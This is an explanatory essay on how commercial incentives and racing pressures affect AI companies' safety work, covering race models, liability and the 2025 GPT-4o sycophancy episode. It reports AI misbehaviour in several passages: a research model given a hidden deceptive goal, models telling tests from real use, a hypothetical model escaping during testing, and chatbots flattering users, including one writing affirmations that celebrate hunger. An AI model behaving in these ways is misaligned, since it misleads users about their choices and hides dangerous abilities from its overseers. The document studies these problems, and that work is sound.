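# Commercial incentives and safe AI: how the drive to be first and to profit affects AI companies, and whether governance can change it

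## How technology companies are rewarded, and what safe AI asks of them

A commercial incentive is anything that makes one course of action pay better than another, for a company or the people in it. In the technology industry, the largest rewards have gone to companies that grew fast and came to dominate a new market. Their investors, founders and employees make most of their money from rising share prices. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) raise money and pay their staff in the same way. But these companies warn that their own product could cause harm on a very large scale, and reducing that risk takes time and money. Economists, AI researchers and the companies themselves disagree about whether the rewards for speed make AI less safe.

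### Venture capital and the single winner

A young technology company seldom has the profits or property that a bank wants before it lends, so it sells shares instead, often to a venture capital fund. The fund pools money from pension funds, universities and rich individuals. Its managers buy stakes in many young companies and hope to sell them years later at a much higher price.

Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, $100 million in all, with these (invented) results:

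| Number of companies | Each returns | The fund receives |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | nothing | $0 |
| 3 | its stake | $15 million |
| 2 | 3 times its stake | $30 million |
| 1 | 100 times its stake | $500 million |

The fund has multiplied its money more than fivefold, and nearly all of the gain came from one company. If that company had failed too, the managers would have had $45 million left.

Suppose one of the 20 founders must choose between two plans. The cautious plan would make the company a solid number two and return twice the stake for certain. The bold plan has a 5% chance of dominating the market and returning 100 times the stake, and otherwise returns nothing. On average the bold plan returns five times the stake (0.05 × 100), so the investors prefer it, as they would at any chance of success above 2%. The founder has only one company and may reasonably prefer the cautious plan. The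 fund also runs a risk. If all 20 companies follow the bold plan and their fortunes are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Investors accept this risk because there is no limit on what they can gain from a company, while they can lose only their stake.

Returns in real funds are also concentrated in a few investments, though they are rarely as high. *The European venture capital landscape* (Prencipe, 2017) examines about 3,600 investments backed by the European Investment Fund, a public investor, between 1996 and 2015. Of those that had ended, 70% lost money. The 4% that returned more than five times their cost produced almost half of the proceeds, and the average return was only 1.16 times the cost. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports similar figures from other data, with 65% of financings returning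 less than was invested and 4% returning ten times or more.

This arithmetic applies best to early investors. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). Nobody who invested at that price can expect a hundredfold return, which would require a company worth $85 trillion. But these investors paid about 65 times the previous year's revenue of $13.1 billion, which makes sense only if they too expected sales to multiply.

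### Why people want to be first

A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain in profit or market share that comes from entering a market before rivals. Economists usually trace it to a few sources. Patents or accumulated experience may protect the pioneer's lead in technology. The pioneer may acquire scarce resources before anyone else wants them. Its customers may face switching costs, the expense and bother of moving to another supplier. Some products also have network effects, which means they become more useful as more people use them, as the telephone did.

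Each of these has a plausible counterpart in AI. Computing power is scarce, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), so a latecomer may find the chips already taken. A business that has built its software around one model must adapt and retest that software before switching to another, and a popular model attracts more outside programmers to write tools for it. A technology lead may also help a company extend that lead. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). That figure does not measure how much faster the work went, but it explains why a company might expect a better model to help it build the next one. However, pioneers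 in many industries have lost their lead to followers who learned from their mistakes.

The stakes rise further in a winner-take-all market, where a small lead over rivals brings most of the revenue. Recorded music is a standard example, since a singer slightly less popular than the star may sell a small fraction as many records. The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook, who popularized the term, argued that such markets attract too many contestants and too much investment, because each entrant considers its own chance of winning but ignores how its entry lowers everyone else's. This matters for safety because a company that delays a product by a month may lose its position for good if AI is winner-take-all, but only about a month of extra sales if it is not.

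The people inside a company have their own reasons to hurry. Young technology companies pay staff partly in shares or in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today. If the share price triples, the holder of an option can keep the difference. If it collapses, the option is worthless but the holder owes nothing. Like the venture fund, an employee with options therefore has a large possible gain and a limited loss. The sums can be enormous. Anthropic's seven founders together held about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at its November 2026 stock market listing price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

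Being first brings recognition as well as money. Scientists credit a discovery to whoever publishes it first, and a researcher who reaches the same result a month later gets very little credit. Fame also helps a company hire, since many able researchers want to work where the newest results come from. Even a laboratory with no shareholders would therefore be under some pressure to be first.

### What safe development requires

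Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its users and society want, including when nobody is checking. Developers train a model on examples and feedback rather than writing its behavior line by line, and a model that behaves well in training may still behave badly elsewhere. Researchers have not fully worked out why this happens or how to prevent it.

Some of that research produces nothing to sell, yet it uses staff and computing power that could have gone into a product. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a version of Claude with a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing merely helpful. The aim was to learn whether standard training methods would remove the deception, Vox reported in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

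Safety work (research, testing, safeguards and delays meant to prevent harm from a model) also includes a lot of checking before release, which has become harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey on which experts from more than 30 countries advised, warned that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Tests can also be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. One such safeguard might be a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The filter uses computing power and sometimes blocks honest customers.

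The most expensive requirement is a willingness to delay or withhold a product. In 2026, OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that the model did not meet the company's safety standards (Business Today, *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed delay on a larger scale. In a September 2026 essay, he argued for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that if this bought "even an extra year or two" for alignment research, it could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026).

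Little is known about how much companies spend on safety work. Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" in its prospectus for investors but gave no total, as Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company had earlier said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. This figure is a rough guide at best, because it covers one week at one company and leaves out salaries and any sales lost to delay.

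### Who pays and who benefits

An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's action that falls on people outside the transaction, so it does not appear in the company's accounts. Factory smoke is the textbook example because the neighbors breathe it, but neither the owner nor the customers pay for the harm.

Suppose, for example, that a month's delay would cost an AI company $1 billion in sales, and the tests it runs in that month would lower the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected saving is $5 billion, so the delay is well worth it for the world. But if only a tenth of the damage would fall on the company, its own expected saving is $500 million, and it loses money by waiting. Shareholders also can't lose more than the value of their shares, however large the disaster, and the same limit on losses makes venture investors bold.

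Some of the benefit of a company's safety work goes to its competitors. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring public backlash and new regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that prevents such an incident would therefore protect rivals who paid nothing toward preventing it, which gives each company some reason to leave the expense to the others. The company also protects itself, since causing an accident would damage its own business. Faster development can benefit outsiders too. If AI helps doctors find a cure a year sooner, patients who never paid the company benefit, and a delay would deprive them of that benefit.

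### The companies and the money at stake

Frontier companies build the most capable general AI models of their time. The best known in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In June 2026, Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but added that the lead could be short-lived.

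Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because US law requires a company to publish its accounts before it sells shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, Financial Express reported from the filing, but its operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Customers wanted more computing power than the company had reserved, so it bought $5 billion worth at short notice and at much higher prices. A $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program added to the loss. The net loss was $23.29 billion, mainly because of an accounting adjustment to convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares.

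Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months and that the company has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. At the third quarter's pace, the whole commitment equals about 13 years of revenue, and the part due within 12 months equals about one year. Anthropic owes up to about $120 billion each to Google and SpaceX's AI unit, which are also its competitors.

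Commitments of this kind add to the pressure to sell. A company with $12 billion of revenue and $10 billion of costs makes a profit of $2 billion. If its costs rise and fall with use, a 10% drop in sales cuts that profit by 10%, to $1.8 billion. If its costs are fixed, the same drop cuts profit by 60%, to $0.8 billion. Anthropic is closer to the second case. Most of its cloud contracts cannot be canceled, and it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft large sums "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But its customers mostly pay for what they use. The company warned that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, as NDTV Profit noted in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, so holding back a model threatens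 the income it needs to cover its fixed costs.

The pressure has limits. Anthropic's cash is almost twice its commitments for the next year, so a short delay would not threaten its survival. A company whose customers already want more computing than it can supply may also lose fewer sales by postponing a model than in the example.

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in September 2026, according to Business Today. This is an annualized figure, typically one month's sales multiplied by 12, and Anthropic calculates its own differently, so the two are not directly comparable. Google can draw on its advertising business, but its spending is on the same scale. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, much of it for AI data centers. Shareholders can punish a company for spending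 too much as well as for growing too slowly. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $500 billion of market value in one day in October after it reported slower growth in search revenue and a negative cash flow, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

### Where people disagree

People who accept all of these figures still draw opposite conclusions, partly because they disagree about whether companies benefit from being first. If leads in AI fade within months, a company loses little by waiting, and much of the hurry is mistaken. But even a cautious company has a strong reason to hurry if a lead lasts or helps produce the next one.

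They also disagree about whether the pressure reduces safety work. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that both companies published warnings about AI, released stronger models and filed to go public within the same two weeks of June. A critic can take this as a sign that the companies put profit ahead of safety. A defender can answer that sales pay for safety research and that customers prefer products they can trust; Anthropic told its investors that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. The timing alone cannot settle the disagreement, because it does not show how much safety work the companies would have done with less money at stake.

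If commercial incentives do make AI less safe, there are several ways to try to change them. A company can write a public purpose into its legal structure, rivals can agree to slow down together, and governments can make unsafe products expensive. Acting alone is hard because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei's call for pacing faces this problem. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will do the rest only if the whole industry does too.

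## The case that competing to be first lowers safety

In a race to the bottom, each company cuts safety work because its rivals are cutting theirs or might. This can happen even if no company is reckless. Suppose two companies would both like to test their models for three more months, but whichever releases first will take most of the market. Each does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both end up testing less than either wanted.

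Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this argument. These models can show which conditions the argument depends on and how much the danger grows under those conditions, but they cannot prove that real companies behave this way.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

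A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company's enmity can be purely financial. Because shareholders' losses are limited, they may lose as much when a rival takes the whole market as they would in a disaster.

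Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win. That is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower: the chance that the leader's AI is safe, times the value of a rival's success. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. It has no reason to overtake as long as

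*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore wins with a safety level of Δ/*e*, or with complete safety if the gap is at least as large as *e*.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower could overtake a leader that took every precaution by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. That is worth almost 0.8 to the follower, against 0.5 for letting the leader win. So the leader must cut its precautions too, until its safety level falls to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At that point the follower gets 0.2 whether or not it overtakes, and gives up. The leader wins, just as it would have if both teams had taken every precaution, but the chance of disaster is now 60% instead of zero.

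### More rivals, more hostility and more information

Close races are the dangerous ones in this model. To see how often they occur, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A larger μ means that capability counts for more and cutting corners for less. At μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
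|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race closer. The average gap between the top two falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. If the teams know nothing about each other, each of five has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its carelessness is less likely to matter. Hostility also increases the danger because a team that dreads a rival's victory will accept more risk to prevent it.

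More surprisingly, teams can take fewer precautions when they know how far apart they are. Two teams that know nothing about their strengths must choose their precautions for an average race, and at μ = 2 they have no reason to cut any. If they can see the gap, they cut precautions whenever it is narrow. This is a problem for AI policy because public test scores and frequent releases show companies roughly where they stand.

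Some of these results depend on the details of the model. If each team knows only its own capability, then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is therefore 4% with five teams and 5% with two. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyzes a different contest, in which players compete through a risky activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger in that model comes from having a second competitor, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Rivalry is dangerous in all of these models, but they differ on whether adding more competitors increases the danger.

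### Racing toward a result that nobody wants

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

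An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, every company would lose 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. The winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so every company would prefer that nobody build AGI, an outcome worth zero. But if somebody is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out can expect −0.3 × 300 = −90, which is worse than winning.

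Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that such companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The school's article adds that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. That explanation is possible, but a company that only wanted the rewards of winning could give the same one. The reasoning also fails for a company whose departure would noticeably slow the others or make them safer, because leaving would reduce the risk it faces.

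Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, where AGI is still worth having, companies spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk of catastrophe. Above it, the extra resources raise that risk.

### Releasing a product too early

A first-mover advantage can also lead companies to release a finished product too soon. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when this happens in a model of two companies. Each has an AI product that may be unsafe, and can either release it now or test it for one period first. With the market to itself, a company earns 1 per period from a safe product and pays a liability *L* if the product turns out to be unsafe. A company that releases first keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters.

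Suppose the tests catch every fault, each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and *L* is 4.5. Releasing an untested product then loses money on average, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1. Two companies that wanted to maximize their combined profit would always test. But each may gain by going first. That gain matters only if both products are safe, since otherwise the two never compete for the same customers in the second period. If the products' risks are moderately correlated, both are safe with a probability of 72%, and the gain is 0.72 times the first mover's market share above one half:

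| First mover's later market share | Expected gain from going first | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.036 | Both test |
| 60% | 0.072 | Both test or both release, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 70% | 0.144 | Both release untested products |

With a 70% share, the gain exceeds the loss of 0.1, so each company releases regardless of what its rival does. Choi and colleagues attribute release in the 60% case to fear of missing out. A company that releases alone bears the whole expected loss of 0.1, which is more than it gains. If its rival releases, the company does better by releasing too, because they split the market and each bears a loss of only 0.05. Both would earn more if both tested, but neither wants to be the only one that waits.

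The problem is worse when two companies build on much the same methods, because both products are then more likely to be safe, which makes an early lead more valuable. If tests are faulty, however, a company may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's release. The companies in the example do not race when the first mover's share is 55%, so the argument depends on a large enough first-mover advantage, and only evidence from real markets can establish that.

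### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

A company might hurry because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two causes. Gan models a "takeoff" period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower company knows more about how to control its AI when it reaches each level of capability.

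| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The difference comes from how much one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.25 percentage points, which just offsets receiving profits a month later. Racing companies require 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 offset the later profits, another 0.5 arise because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

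The share of the danger due to the prize depends on whether Gan removes the prize first or first makes companies count all of their own hazard. The order matters because the prize and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects: a company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard will take bigger risks for the same prize. Removing the prize first eliminates 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies already count all of their own hazard, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%.

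These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability research. The model therefore does not predict an 18-month race. What it adds is the comparison with a common rule, and that comparison moves a lot when the inputs change:

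- If the race takes 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84.
- If arriving early matters half as much for winning the prize, the race lasts 29 months and the risk falls from 75% to 49%.
- If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the prize explains 44% of the gap on average.
- If that chance is below about 12%, companies would spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even without a prize.

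The last case matters because, as Gan notes, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed race, so they can't be compared directly with his figure.

The most important assumption is that the companies learn from safety research during the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow the companies down. Gan also leaves out what users would gain from having better AI sooner, so 69 months is the best pace for the three companies but not necessarily for society.

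Companies cannot easily escape the race on their own. When one company slows to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors are more hopeful. In their model, a believable promise by one company to be careful leads its competitors to slow down as well.

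### Races with many rounds

The companies in these models mostly choose once, but real companies can watch their rivals and respond. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds and copy the strategies that earn the most. Unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

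In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything companies earn along the way. If all companies are unsafe, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, so safety is better for the group only if the chance of a setback exceeds 33%. But an unsafe company wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. Against a rival that is equally likely to be either, an unsafe company can expect three-quarters of the prize, and a safe company only a quarter. Once speed is included, safe companies do better only if the chance of a setback is above 78%. When that chance is between 33% and 78%, all the companies would earn more if everyone were safe, but the unsafe ones take over.

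In a long race, by contrast, where the prize is far away and companies depend on what they earn in each round, safe companies can prevail, as can those that start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Han and colleagues also find cases in which setbacks are so unlikely that everyone would benefit from more risk. AI has features of both kinds of race. Frontier companies earn money from each new model, as in a long race, but a company that expects AI to automate AI research soon may believe it is in a short one.

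Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game online, and 340 finished. They paired participants, told them they represented companies in a technology race, and had them choose Safe or Unsafe in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and paid slightly more. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each time. When the game ended, the player who was ahead received a bonus worth £2, but might lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of Unsafe choices. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

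People chose Unsafe in 64% of rounds when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, but it was not. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that if players reliably copy what pays, theory predicts Unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time in the three groups. Real players were more careful than that at 10% and 60%, and far less careful at 90%.

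The rival's previous move did predict Unsafe choices. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. Players who were ahead were clearly more careful only after rounds in which both had chosen Safe, and even that result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Both findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

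The experiment somewhat supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals. It does not show that competition causes carelessness, because it had no comparison group of players without rivals. The players also risked only their own small winnings, while an AI company may put outsiders at risk and has managers, lawyers and a reputation to think about.

### If the prize is smaller, or safety helps

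The pressure to cut precautions weakens when being first is worth less. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the slightest lead wins the whole prize, so a small cut in precautions can decide the outcome. The essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* argues that unrealistic assumptions drive the safety race in the simplest models. If a small cut improves a company's chances only a little, it may not be worth the added risk. But a moderate advantage can still be enough to make cutting precautions worthwhile. In Gan's main scenario, a company that is a full year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one-third if all three are level. Companies also act on what they expect, so if they wrongly believe that the first to arrive will win everything, they may race just as they would if it were true.

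The models also assume that safety work slows development, and critics reply that it often speeds it up. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the Armstrong paper, pointed out that teams need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. Today's chatbots, for example, are trained on human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's answers and it learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed this method partly to align AI, but it also made language models much more useful to paying customers, so a company that had skipped this work to save time would have had a worse product.

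This reply weakens the result but does not overturn it. The earlier example had two teams with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the first 0.6 of safety does not slow them down, because the product needs it, the follower gains nothing by going below 0.6. The leader can then keep its safety at 0.8 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. Competition still puts pressure on safety work that does not improve the product, such as tests for rare dangers that customers would never notice.

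Better safety methods can also encourage companies to go faster, much as a driver with better brakes may speed up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept using 50% of their computing power for capability research. Instead they raise that share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%.

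## The case that profit pulls AI away from its users' and the public's interests

In the race models, rivals create the pressure to skip tests. A company with no rivals has no reason to hurry, but it may still profit from a product that harms people. Much of the harm may fall on outsiders. The company also judges its success by what people click on and pay for, which is not always what is good for them.

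### Harm that the company does not pay for

Suppose a company without rivals would gain 100 by releasing a model now instead of after more safety work. Early release also causes an expected harm of 150, of which the company expects to bear 20 through lawsuits, repairs and lost sales. The company releases the model now because it expects a net gain of 80, even though society as a whole, including the company, can expect to lose 50. It would wait only if it expected to bear more than 100 of the 150.

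The example leaves out what customers gain. If having the model early is worth 60 to them beyond the price they pay, the total is a gain of 10, and releasing is the right decision. The externality argument therefore shows that a company can make the profitable choice without learning whether it is good for everyone, but it does not prove that companies always release too soon.

Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would help, but only up to a point, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A 1% chance of a disaster that costs $15 trillion is an expected harm of $150 billion. A company with $2 trillion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $20 billion. Even under a perfect legal system, then, the company would count only $20 billion of the $150 billion in expected harm. It would also have no financial reason to make the disaster smaller unless it could bring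 the cost below $2 trillion, since a $5 trillion disaster would still bankrupt it.

Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the effect. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also asked whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on 2025 accounts, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, and most start-ups could not. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic could depended on whether investors would put in more money. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments have since grown to more than $120 billion. For the largest companies, limited liability now matters mainly in disasters that cause well over $20 billion in damage, and Trout thinks other problems, such as the race for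 market share, distort their decisions more.

A company's incentive to be careful also depends on who gets hurt. Customers who learn that a product is dangerous can stop buying it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even without a lawsuit. Bystanders can't apply that pressure because they aren't buying the product. Trout gives the example of a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has bought it, and commits crimes on other people's computers. But even customers can protect themselves only from dangers they notice, and they may not notice some of the ways a chatbot can harm them because those are pleasant.

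### Measuring what users want

A company cannot directly observe whether a chatbot has improved someone's life, but it can count approval clicks, time spent and subscription renewals. These measures are usually reasonable, since people tend to return to things that help them. They fail when people enjoy something they would not choose on reflection. A man with a bad business plan may like hearing that it is brilliant, but later wish someone had pointed out the flaws before he spent his savings. An essay on jasmi.news describes this as a conflict between first-order preferences, which determine what people click on, and second-order preferences, which are about what they want to want.

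The choice of measure matters more for a chatbot than for most products because developers build it into the training. The score that an answer earns in training can combine several reward signals. Suppose one signal scores the quality of an answer and another predicts whether the user will approve. With invented scores out of 10:

| | Quality | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
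|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The training favors honesty until approval counts for more than a third of the total, at which point it favors flattery. A modest change in approval's share can therefore produce a large change in behavior. Something similar happened in April 2025 to ChatGPT, the world's most widely used chatbot.

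### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the new version praised almost anything. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning flattery of users or excessive agreement with them. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

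OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

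The company had several chances to catch the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines discouraged it, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. The automated test results looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers who chatted with the model before release felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they described a change in tone and style and did not name sycophancy.

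OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and the testers' unease, and it released the update because users had responded well. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer account, the company called the release "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to give more weight to what expert testers notice, and to block a launch over a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. It also said it had not appreciated how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

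Nothing in this account shows that OpenAI knowingly chose flattery for money. The episode fits the argument about measurement better than it fits an explanation based on greed or shortened safety testing. The company asked users what they liked, trained the model to provide more of it, and treated their approval as a reason to release. Because approval also brings customers back, the error would not have shown up in the training or the sales figures, and public complaints exposed it instead.

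### What flattery does to people

The withdrawn update was an extreme case of sycophancy, which is common in AI models. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 11,587 requests and statements, including ordinary questions about personal problems, and found that the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. 2,000 of the items were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, chosen because the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

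The researchers then tested the effect in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an answer that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Flattering compared with critical AI | Imagined disputes | Real disputes |
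|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% to 15% higher | 9% higher |

People were also 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering chatbot again, and they often called it objective or fair. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Telling readers that an answer came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence.

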